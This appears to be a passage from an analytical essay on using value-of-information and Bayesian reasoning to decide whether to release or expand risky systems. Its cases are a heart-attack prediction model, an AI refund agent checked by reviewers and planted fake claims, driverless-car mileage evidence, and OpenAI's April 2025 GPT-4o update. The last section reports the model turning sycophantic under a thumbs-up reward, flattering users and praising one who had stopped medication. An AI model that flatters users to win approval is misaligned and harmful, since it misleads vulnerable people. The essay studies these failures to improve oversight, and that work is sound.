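That is small for one patient, but a panel that writes national guidelines makes the choice for everyone. The United States has more than 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the annual loss from uncertainty is equivalent to 400 missed cases or 19,600 needless treatments. These figures express the same loss and should not be added together. Avoiding 400 missed cases would not save 400 lives, because the treatment doesn't always work. Sadatsafavi and colleagues concluded that more validation looked worthwhile, since such studies often reuse existing data and cost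 little.

The 95% confidence interval for the model's advantage runs from −0.0050 to +0.0055, so a conventional statistical test would find no significant difference between using the model and treating everyone. In the journal version, *Value-of-Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2023), Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue that a risk-neutral panel should still recommend the model if it can reverse the decision at low cost, because the model has the higher expected net benefit. The width of the interval matters for a separate decision, whether to collect more data. People who release AI systems often confuse these decisions and hold a system back because they have doubts about it, even when they could release it and keep testing.

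### How many more patients to test

Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated the EVSI of a further study to choose its size. In their fastest method, a computer draws possible true values for the death rate and the model's detection and false-alarm rates. It uses those values to simulate a study of N patients, adds the results to the existing data, picks the strategy that now looks best, and records that strategy's net benefit under the drawn values. The EVSI is the average of these net benefits over a million runs, minus the expected net benefit of the best strategy on present evidence.

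At the 2% threshold, testing 1,000 more patients is worth 0.00101 per treatment decision, equivalent to avoiding 806 missed cases a year across the country. Perfect information would be equivalent to avoiding 1,004, so the first 1,000 patients provide about four fifths of the possible gain, and going beyond 4,000 adds very little. At thresholds of 5% and 10%, the EVPI was zero because no plausible result would have changed the choice of strategy.

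The 1,004 cases correspond to an EVPI of 0.00125, two and a half times the figure from the earlier paper. Both calculations use a sample of 500 with 43 deaths, but they differ in the prior. The earlier paper's bootstrap adds nothing to the data, while the later calculation's flat prior has the same effect as adding two imaginary patients to the data on each rate. For the detection rate, one is a death the model caught and the other is a death it missed, so misses rise from 2 to 3. With only 43 real deaths, that one extra miss is enough to cancel nearly all the benefit of the 147 spared treatments. The model's expected advantage falls from 0.0020 to about 0.0002, which raises the EVPI because information is worth most when two options are nearly tied.

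A bootstrap can also underestimate the value of more data when the sample is too small. At a threshold of 1%, 13% of the 500 patients fell below the threshold, and none of them died. Resampling can never produce a death among patients who all survived, so the model seems certain to be better and further study seems worthless. In simulations at this threshold, the average EVPI rose when the sample grew from 250 to 500, although more data should leave less to learn. This flaw would be much worse with catastrophic failures that nobody has yet observed.

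To settle on a size, the researchers also need to subtract the cost. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, give the rule as

net value of a study = M × EVSI(N) − W × N

where M is the number of patients for whom doctors will use the model before something replaces it, and W is the effort of recruiting one more patient, expressed in the same units as net benefit. The best N is the one that makes this largest. W is hard to set, because someone has to say how much recruiting effort one missed case is worth.

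They left W out of their own example, a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. To have a 90% chance of meeting conventional targets for statistical precision, they would have needed 1,181 patients in London. Going from 522 patients to 1,181 would have raised the expected gain by only 8.8%, so they recommended 522.

### The refund agent

Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculated the value of a check done before anyone uses the system. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) works through an example of a check on a system in use. In the example, which uses synthetic figures, a company lets an AI agent handle refunds. One case in 100 is unsafe, because either the agent made an error or the customer is cheating, and each unsafe case that gets through costs the company $200. The company will accept an expected loss of up to $300,000 a year. Staff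 can review 600 cases a day before payment, and they catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see.

This kind of review works as a filter, so most of its value comes from preventing harm directly. An unreviewed case has an expected loss of 1% × $200 = $2. If the agent handles V cases a day and reviewers stop a share d of the unsafe ones, the expected annual loss is

L = 365 × V × $2 × (1 − d)

At 300 cases a day, this comes to $219,000 with no review, which is within the limit. The company could handle up to 410 cases a day without reviewers.

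The company wants to expand to 1,644 cases a day, or about 600,000 a year. Without review, it would then lose $1,200,120 a year. To cut that loss to $300,000, reviewers must stop 75% of the unsafe cases. With 600 reviews a day, they see 36.5% of all cases and catch 85% of the unsafe ones they see, so they stop 31% of all unsafe cases. Stopping 75% would mean reviewing about 88% of all cases, which takes 1,451 reviews a day.

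| Cases per day | Reviews available per day | Share of unsafe cases to stop | Share stopped | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 600 | 0% | 85% | $32,850 |
| 920 | 600 | 55% | 55% | $299,300 |
| 1,644 | 600 | 75% | 31% | $827,820 |
| 1,644 | 1,451 | 75% | 75% | $299,774 |

In a pilot at 300 cases a day, losses would be about a tenth of the limit and the reviewers would have time to spare. The same team would still be far too small after the expansion, because the number of cases rises more than fivefold while the number of reviews stays the same.

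The limit also forces the company to buy reviews that cost more than they save. In Srivastava's scenario, the agent saves $4 per case. A review costs $1.80 and uses up half of that saving, but prevents an average of $1.70 in losses, so each review leaves the company $2.10 worse off. The expanded agent would be worth $1,200,120 a year after losses with no reviewers, and about $88,000 with 1,451 reviews a day. Howard's formulas contain no loss limit, and a company that followed them with these figures would hire no reviewers. If the limit exists because wrong refunds also damage trust or encourage fraud, the company would do better to estimate those costs and add them to the $200.

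One cheaper control is to use automated checks that send suspicious cases to a human reviewer. This would raise the agent's annual value to $2,009,787, with an expected loss of $333,033, which is 11% over the limit. Capping the volume at 1,400 cases a day would reduce the expected loss to $283,605 and the annual value to $1,711,497. The company would give up about $298,000 a year to avoid about $49,000 in expected losses. Auditing refunds after payment is another cheaper control, but it would leave the expected loss above $1 million even if the audit recovered half the money from the unsafe refunds it found.

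### What it is worth to test the reviewers

So far the 85% has been an assumption. The company can check it by planting fake unsafe refunds among the real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop. If it plants 59 and the reviewers stop them all, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 95%.

Srivastava works out what such a test is worth in dollars. The company's prior for the share of unsafe cases its controls would stop has an average of 70%, below the required 75%, so for now it is not allowed to expand. Expanding would bring in $1.5 million a year before losses. He calculates an EVSI of $364,648 for planting 59 cases and an EVPI of $1,139,964.

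The test has value only because of the loss limit. The $1.5 million is more than the company would lose even if its controls stopped nothing, so without the limit it would expand regardless of the test result.

The EVPI is also too high. It equals $1.5 million minus the expected loss when 70% of unsafe cases are stopped, which assumes that a company that knew the true share could always expand. But the company still could not expand under the limit if the true share were below 75%. Under Srivastava's prior, the chance that it is 75% or more is about 33%, so perfect information is worth about $421,000. Planting 59 cases would provide about 87% of that value. It seems to provide only a third when compared with Srivastava's EVPI, and a manager might therefore wrongly pay for a much larger test.

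### Trial runs in which no money moves

Srivastava also considers a more independent agent that would pay refunds up to a cap without asking anyone. His risk rules allow only a shadow run, in which the agent decides real cases but nobody carries out its decisions. He gives the $15,000 run an EVSI of zero for business value because an agent that pays no refunds saves no staff time, so the company learns nothing about the savings.

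The company does learn how often the agent makes mistakes. If the error rate is low enough, it might allow a live trial in which a person approves each refund. EVSI is always calculated for a particular decision, so a run that is worth nothing for one decision can be worth a lot for another. Srivastava does not estimate the run's value for the trial decision, so his case for spending the $15,000 rests on judgement. An analyst could estimate that value with the usual formula, using "allow the live trial" and "refuse it" as the two actions.

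The zero also depends on his choice to keep savings and losses in separate accounts. A company that subtracted losses from savings, as Howard's formulas do, would find some business value in the same run if a high error rate could make it drop the project.

In his scenario, a live pilot of the independent agent would cost $200,000, but its EVPI is only $88,629, so the company should reject the pilot. Another version of the agent, which pays each refund after a person approves it, has the highest EVSI of all the projects he compares, at $335,104 for a $140,000 pilot. However, his risk rules would forbid the full-scale version regardless of the pilot's results, so the pilot is worth nothing for that decision. The EVSI was high because the calculation left out those rules.

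### Why most of the assumptions hold

In both cases the same decision comes up hundreds of thousands of times a year. Errors are common enough to count, and an average is a sensible guide because good and bad luck largely cancel out. The outcomes are also easy to observe, since a patient is either alive or dead after 30 days and a company can trace a wrong refund in its accounts. The loss from any single mistake has a known upper limit, so the outcome model can be complete and every loss in it finite (assumption 3).

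Testing does no damage either (assumption 4). Rereading the records of an old trial cannot hurt the patients, and staff can cancel a planted refund that slips through. The refund company bears most of the loss from its own decision, as assumption 5 requires. A guideline panel does not, but its calculation counts the patients' interests through the exchange rate of 49.

Assumption 2, that detection rates and behaviour stay the same, is safer for the heart attack model than for the refund agent. Patients don't change their chances of dying in response to a validation study, but people who cheat on refunds may respond to the chance of being caught. Srivastava gives an example with payoffs of 2 for successful cheating, −3 for getting caught and 0.3 for an honest claim. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of detection is below 34%. With 600 checks a day that catch 85% of the abuse they cover,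 the chance falls below 34% once there are more than 1,500 cases a day, and at 1,644 it is 31%. Expansion could therefore attract more fraud as well as leave more of it unchecked.

In his main scenario, 1% of cases are unsafe at any volume. If that share rose to 2% at 1,644 cases a day, the company would have to stop 87.5% of the unsafe cases. Reviewers who catch 85% could not do that even if they checked every case.

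### When the evidence no longer applies

Assumption 6, that the evidence applies to the system as people will use it, begins to fail in both cases. For the heart attack model, the main risk is using it on a new population. With all 23,034 American patients, the EVPI at the 2% threshold falls to zero, but it accounts only for uncertainty from a limited sample, not for how the model would perform at a hospital whose patients are older or get different care. Sadatsafavi and colleagues warn that the trial's strict protocol may have made its American and foreign patients more alike than the two groups in a typical validation study. The COVID-19 calculation likewise relied on the assumption that London would resemble the eight other regions that supplied the data.

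A new version of the model causes a similar problem. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, fitted a heart attack model to 1,231 GUSTO patients from one region and tested it on 1,717 from another. They then estimated how much the measured gain in net benefit could vary with different random samples of patients. At the 2% threshold, 58% of the variance came from the sample used to build the model and 42% from the sample used to test it. A larger test sample would reduce only the variance from testing. That is enough for a hospital that will keep using this model, but a developer who rebuilds it from new data may get one that performs quite differently.

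The first change for the refund agent is volume, which rises from 300 cases a day to 1,644. Srivastava lets a company apply savings measured at the lower volume to the higher one only after it has stated and tested a reason to expect them to carry over, and applied a discount. With a 15% discount, the low estimate of the annual value is $164,750, above his minimum of $100,000, but with a 50% discount it falls to $35,147. The argument that the savings will carry over is based on eight weekly observations.

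The reviewers' detection rate needs its own discount, since people who have to work faster may miss more. Even if they stopped all 59 planted cases in the pilot, Srivastava would credit them with at most the 85% in the plan, and a 15% discount reduces that to about 72%. The expected loss would then be $434,826, even with 1,451 reviews a day. The company would have to plant cases at close to full volume to show that its controls are good enough.

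He allows no discount for greater authority. Evidence about an agent that recommends refunds does not count for one that pays them, and evidence from a trial in which people checked every case does not count once they check only a sample. These rules, like his other thresholds, are a prototype that no company has tested in practice. The rule about authority makes sense, though, because while a person approves every refund, the company measures the combined losses of the agent and the person, and can't tell from them how many of the agent's mistakes the person caught. A company can calculate the effect of a higher volume by changing V in the formula for the expected loss, but if the approver leaves, it has no measured loss rate for the agent alone to put in the formula. To get one, it would have to record what the agent proposed before each approval, or go back to a shadow run.

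## Driverless cars: what accident-free miles can show

The refund company could count its mistakes because one case in 100 was unsafe. Road deaths are far rarer. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a small fleet of driverless cars could run for years without a death even if it were no safer than human drivers. The owner's estimate of the fleet's safety after a clean record therefore depends heavily on her prior.

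### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If a car has a probability r of a death on each mile, and the miles are independent, its chance of covering n miles without a death is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting r at the human rate and that chance at 5% gives

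n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

In classical statistics, driving about 275 million miles without a death gives 95% confidence that a fleet's true death rate is below the human one, because a fleet at least as dangerous as human drivers would get that far without a death at most 5% of the time. Strigini (2021) points out that a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence before the cars went on sale.

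A fleet that has some deaths needs to drive many more miles than one with none. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) cites RAND's estimate that showing a death rate 20% below the human rate would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected along the way.

### What Waymo's record settles

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost RAND's distance, though mostly by carrying passengers after release. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes they had than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault. Its differences and percentages imply roughly these counts:

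| Outcome | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash that set off an airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

With this many crashes, the prior hardly matters. The human figure for injury crashes is adjusted upward because people fail to report about 32% of them, but without that adjustment the reduction would still be about 74%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is independent of Waymo, found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes over an earlier 50 million miles. Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin. Waymo's newer figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they measure a different outcome over a longer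 period.

At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, and an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 5% of the time. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant. It has also simulated its software in past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is useful, but it depends on Waymo's own simulator.

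Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven too few miles, and covers cities that get hardly any snow. It pools the miles from all the software versions the company has used, because separate results for each version would be less certain.

### Two priors and the same clean record

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its car is unsafe. A safe car would have one failure, such as a fatal crash, per billion miles. The fleet then drives 50 million miles without a failure. How much the company should lower its 10% estimate depends on how often an unsafe car would fail.

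If an unsafe car fails once in 10 million miles, it would average five failures over that distance and would have none only 0.67% of the time. A safe car would have none 95.1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the car is unsafe is now

0.1 × 0.0067 / (0.1 × 0.0067 + 0.9 × 0.951) ≈ 0.08%

If an unsafe car fails once in 100 million miles, which is close to the human death rate, it would have a clean record 60.7% of the time. The probability falls only to

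0.1 × 0.607 / (0.1 × 0.607 + 0.9 × 0.951) ≈ 6.6%

| Failure-free miles | Chance unsafe, if unsafe means 1 in 10 million | Chance unsafe, if unsafe means 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 million | 4.0% | 9.2% |
| 50 million | 0.08% | 6.6% |
| 275 million | Practically zero | 0.9% |
| 550 million | Practically zero | 0.08% |

The value of these miles depends on the decision they inform. In the earlier release decision, the company held a model back only if the chance of a flaw was above one in seven. A car company with the same threshold would keep driving after 50 million clean miles, but it would have done so without monitoring, so monitoring is valuable only because it might reveal a failure. If the possible danger is the milder kind of unsafe car, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 8%. That would raise the probability that the car is unsafe from 10%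 to 47%, enough to justify withdrawal.

Accident-free miles have value for a regulator who will allow a bigger fleet only when the probability that the car is unsafe is below 1%. She would need about 24 million such miles if an unsafe car fails once in 10 million miles, and 266 million if it fails once in 100 million. A car that fails more often is quicker to detect, but it also does more harm while she waits.

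### Littlewood and Strigini's limit

Software engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. In 1993, aviation rules required critical aircraft systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that a program met this standard.

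They started with an observer who has no prior knowledge of the failure rate and has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a million of reaching a billion. To get a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer would have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Better statistical methods cannot make up for the missing evidence. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, the observer must have believed in roughly that figure before the test began.

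Finding and fixing faults has diminishing returns, since the faults that cause frequent failures tend to turn up first. Littlewood and Strigini found that in one command and control system, the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and testing can rule that out only through another long run without failures.

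They also considered whether other evidence could justify a strong prior. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, much as reviewers miss the same problems. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but in their judgement not nearly enough. One practical answer is to design the surrounding system so that the software can be less reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, no one could assume that safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

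### The least favourable prior

An assessor can rarely defend a complete prior, but she may be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that this car meets its design goal". Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed, starts from such a statement. It uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the least reassuring conclusion.

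Zhao and colleagues apply it to RAND's question. The assessor has confidence θ that the car's death rate is no higher than a goal ε, and she wants to know whether it is below a limit p. If there have been no deaths in n miles, her confidence that the car is within the limit is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The formula comes from a prior with only two possible rates, one that just meets the goal and one just over the limit. Among cars over the limit, one just over it takes the most accident-free miles to rule out, while a much more dangerous car would be ruled out soon. The 1-in-100-million case above was harder than the 1-in-10-million case for the same reason.

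In their example, the limit is the human death rate and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car meets the goal needs 69 million death-free miles to reach 95% confidence that it is within the limit. One who starts out 50% confident needs about 273 million, nearly the same as RAND's figure, and one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. An expert argument that justified moving from 10% to 90% would replace 407 million miles of driving, one and a half times the total Waymo had driven by June 2026.

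Such an argument might rest on a simple backup system that can stop the car safely and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Even then, no amount of accident-free driving will support a claim that the car is safer than its design goal, because the assessor has said nothing about accident rates below that goal.

If there is a single death, the assessor who was 90% confident would need about 1.56 billion miles by the same method, instead of 69 million. The least favourable prior is now one in which a car that meets the goal has only one death per million billion miles, because a death would then be strong evidence that the car doesn't meet it. Zhao and colleagues chose that figure as the lowest rate current vehicles could achieve. If they had chosen one death per trillion miles, the assessor would need about 920 million miles. The result of a cautious method can therefore depend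 on a number that few people would think to question.

### When the expert is wrong

Nobody has verified the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on what share of similar systems turned out to be safe after long use, once they had passed similar checks. If a method has succeeded all n times it was used, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next product an (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success, so 90% requires eight successes and no failures. For driverless cars, each success would be a fleet shown to meet the goal of 100 times fewer deaths. By RAND's method, each fleet would need 27.5 billion death-free miles to show this. No company has such a track record, so for now the 90% is a judgement.

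In Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, the doubt becomes part of the calculation. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful safety assessments were badly wrong. If an expert's claim has probability P of being right, the failure probability is at most q when it is right, and at most Q when it is wrong, then the risk on the next use is at most

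P × q + (1 − P) × Q

If an expert is 99% confident in a claim of one failure in a billion, and the worst case if she is wrong is one in 1,000, the bound on the risk is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the risk she claimed. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that she is wrong, so claiming one in a trillion at the same confidence would barely lower the bound.

An expert review therefore does more good by checking the argument for mistakes or by finding a second line of defence. In an example from Strigini (2025), an assessor is 90% confident that the risk is no more than one in 10 million, but fears it could be as high as one in 100 if that claim is wrong. This gives an upper bound on the risk of about one in 1,000. If she were sure that the risk was at most one in 10,000 even if the main claim failed, the bound would drop to about one in 100,000.

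Accident-free operation also lowers the bound, but slowly. Someone who is 80% confident in a claim of one in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses before she can accept a bound of one in 10,000. In the meantime, a company can limit its exposure by starting with a few cars and adding more as the record grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) formalizes this practice.

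The prior matters a lot here. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car will never have a fatal crash, and assumes nothing about its crash rate if it can have one. After any distance without a fatal crash, the chance of covering the same distance again without one is at least 97%, whatever that rate is. If she is only 50% confident, the minimum is 83%. For Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant observer, the chance was 50%.

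### Freeways and software updates

On November 11, 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that a separate incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but its cars kept running on surface streets.

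None of this contradicts the 82% figure, because Waymo calculated it for surface streets only, and a car that drives into a closed lane without touching anything has not crashed. Assumption 6 fails here because the evidence comes from different roads, and assumption 3 would fail too if the outcome model listed only crashes. Such a hazard also takes longer to discover from crash counts. The department acted on incursions, which are more frequent than deaths and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

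Detailed records matter for the same reason. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record each failure but not its type, so an assessor cannot tell a needless intervention from a missed danger. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

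The department had already imposed a restriction after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken corrective steps, yet the incursions continued. Carscoops reported later in November that Waymo had issued two safety recalls and that one still had no fix. A fix will create a new version of the software, and someone will have to decide how much the old version's miles count as evidence about the new one.

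Zhao and colleagues calculate how many death-free miles a company's new version needs when the old version has already driven the required 69 million. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs none. If she is 99% sure, it needs about 19 million. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from the start. This is because the old version also had an expert argument giving 90% confidence in its design goal, whereas for the new one the assessor has asserted only that it is probably no worse. If a fresh review could justify the same 90% for the new version, it would need only 69 million miles, about 100 million fewer, even without counting the old version's miles. Waymo likewise assesses each software release separately before using it and does not treat its crash record as proof that the next release is safe.

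A change of surroundings raises the same problem. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven safely through a winter and must now drive through a summer in the same city. In its example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, yet 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less. The paper leaves software changes for later work. In Zhao and colleagues' model, an assessor with 90% confidence in the original goal gets no support from the old miles unless she is more than 10% confident that the new conditions are no worse. If the car were moving from city streets to freeway construction zones, she would need a reason other than its city miles for even that much confidence.

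## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: expert doubts against user data

A crash is bad regardless of what the passengers thought of the ride, so a crash count measures at least part of what matters. OpenAI had a harder measurement problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them to win their approval. Users in a trial liked the new version, partly because of this fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt uneasy about the model before the launch.

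### The checks and the launch

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the update, which combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change was to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns to produce the kinds of responses that reward signals score highly. OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

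OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations used prepared sets of prompts to test personality and skills such as maths and coding. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers also spent time talking to the model, a step the company calls a "vibe check". Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small sample of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users on the existing version.

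The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B test suggested that people liked the update. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it. The company considered holding the update back based only on the testers' concerns, but launched it because of the users' response.

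The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it had potential. In a more worrying example from Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user reported stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of him. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

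### Measuring the wrong outcome

The A/B test measured whether users liked the update, so if users like flattery, a good result is no evidence against it. Suppose 10% of updates are harmfully flattering, and 90% of those win their A/B test, compared with 50% of sound updates. By Bayes' rule, a win raises the probability of harmful flattery from 10% to 17%. In this example, the company should have been slightly more worried about flattery after the test, but it was reassured.

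A larger sample would not have helped, because the test could not distinguish a model people like for being useful from one they like for praising them. With luck removed from the result, flattering updates would win every time, and a win would then raise the probability to 18%.

These percentages are made up, but the direction is realistic. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. Georgetown Law also cites a 2023 study by the AI company Anthropic, in which models trained to predict human preferences often rated a well-written sycophantic answer above an accurate one. The A/B test was also a poor independent check, because it counted the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just used as a reward to train the model.

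Assumption 3 also failed, because the outcome model was incomplete. If an outcome model lists only approval and usage, flattery counts as a gain. Releasing the update is then the best action whether or not the AI flatters users, so an expert's warning about flattery has no value. OpenAI's case was less extreme, since it discussed holding the update back, but its launch process had no figure for the harm to weigh against the gain in approval.

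### How reliable the testers had to be

OpenAI's account gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for its testers, and without these rates nobody could combine the remark with the other results. An analyst can still work backwards to estimate how reliable the remark needed to be.

In the earlier release decision, holding the model gave up its entire gain, so a flag justified holding it only if a flawed model was at least 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as a sound one. OpenAI could instead have delayed the release for a week. This example uses the same made-up figures, with the $100 million gain and the $600 million loss each spread over a year, and assumes that an extra week of testing finds the flaw half the time.

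For a sound update, the week costs 100/52, or about $1.9 million. For a flawed one that would otherwise stay in use for T weeks, the delay saves on average half of 600T/52, or about $5.8 million times T. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9, so the delay is worthwhile if the flag's likelihood ratio exceeds

9 × (100/52) / (300T/52) = 3/T

| How long a flaw would stay in use | Ratio needed for a week's delay | If testers flag 80% of flawed updates, the share of sound ones they can afford to flag |
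|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 5.25 | 15% |
| 1 week | 3 | 27% |
| 2 weeks | 1.5 | 53% |
| Over 3 weeks | Below 1 | Any, because the delay is worthwhile without a flag |

Testers who complain about half of all good updates are still worth listening to if a flaw would last two weeks, but they have to raise far fewer false alarms if users will expose the flaw within four days.

### The case for launching

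The April update was in full use for only about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it, so the first row is the fairest one for the company. OpenAI could reasonably have expected half a billion users to notice any odd behaviour quickly, as they did with the sycophancy. The company wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

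People who know a product well often dislike harmless changes to it. When OpenAI released a safer model that August, some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. People can therefore be uneasy about a model's tone whether an update has made it better or worse. If the testers had said that four of the last five updates felt off, saying so about this one would have been very weak evidence of a problem.

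Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a different account of what the testers said. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team found the update too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be partly true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because staff can easily check for a fault once someone has named it. They could have given the old and new versions a hundred bad business ideas and counted how many each one praised. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. It seems at least as serious that OpenAI didn't turn the vibe checks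 into a test that could settle whether the update was too sycophantic.

The defence based on quick withdrawal also works only for faults that are easy to see. The version OpenAI restored dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding, and it did not replace GPT-4o with a less validating default model until August, about 14 weeks later. For a fault that lasts that long, the ratio in the table falls to about 0.2, so the company should have spent a week testing for flattery even if every tester had been happy.

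Monitoring missed the milder version and the A/B test missed the obvious one because neither measured the harm. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. But the company's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The New York Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases were not confined to the few days of the April update, and the count does not show how many of them flattery caused. Thumbs-up ratings are a bad measure of such harm because a person in a delusion may give high ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.

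### Keeping score of expert remarks

To judge how much weight such remarks deserve, a developer can keep a record of them. Before each launch, and before anyone sees the A/B results, each tester writes down any behaviour that worries them and how likely they think it is to need a fix within, say, two months. After the launch, graders who haven't seen the testers' notes look for the same behaviours in a random sample of conversations. The developer can then count how many of the testers' concerns were real faults and how many were false alarms.

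Major updates are so rare that a single remark can greatly change the estimate of the testers' reliability. OpenAI had released five for GPT-4o in about a year. Suppose the testers flagged the only flawed one and one of the four sound ones. With a flat prior, as in the heart attack calculation, the detection rate is 2/3 and the false-alarm rate is 2/6, so the next flag has a likelihood ratio of 2. If they had flagged none of the sound ones, the ratio would be 4.

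Blind trials would produce evidence faster. Engineers made many candidate versions of the April update, and a developer could give testers a mixture of old versions, rejected ones and some deliberately trained to flatter, much as the refund company planted fake claims. Testers may look harder if they know about the planted faults, so the measured detection rate could be too high. If a flag stops a launch, no one learns whether the flag was right. A developer can find out by releasing some flagged updates to a small group and measuring the suspected harm.

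OpenAI already scores its software's forecasts this way. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the bad replies to predict the rate of each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same grader to real use and compared the resulting rates with the predictions.

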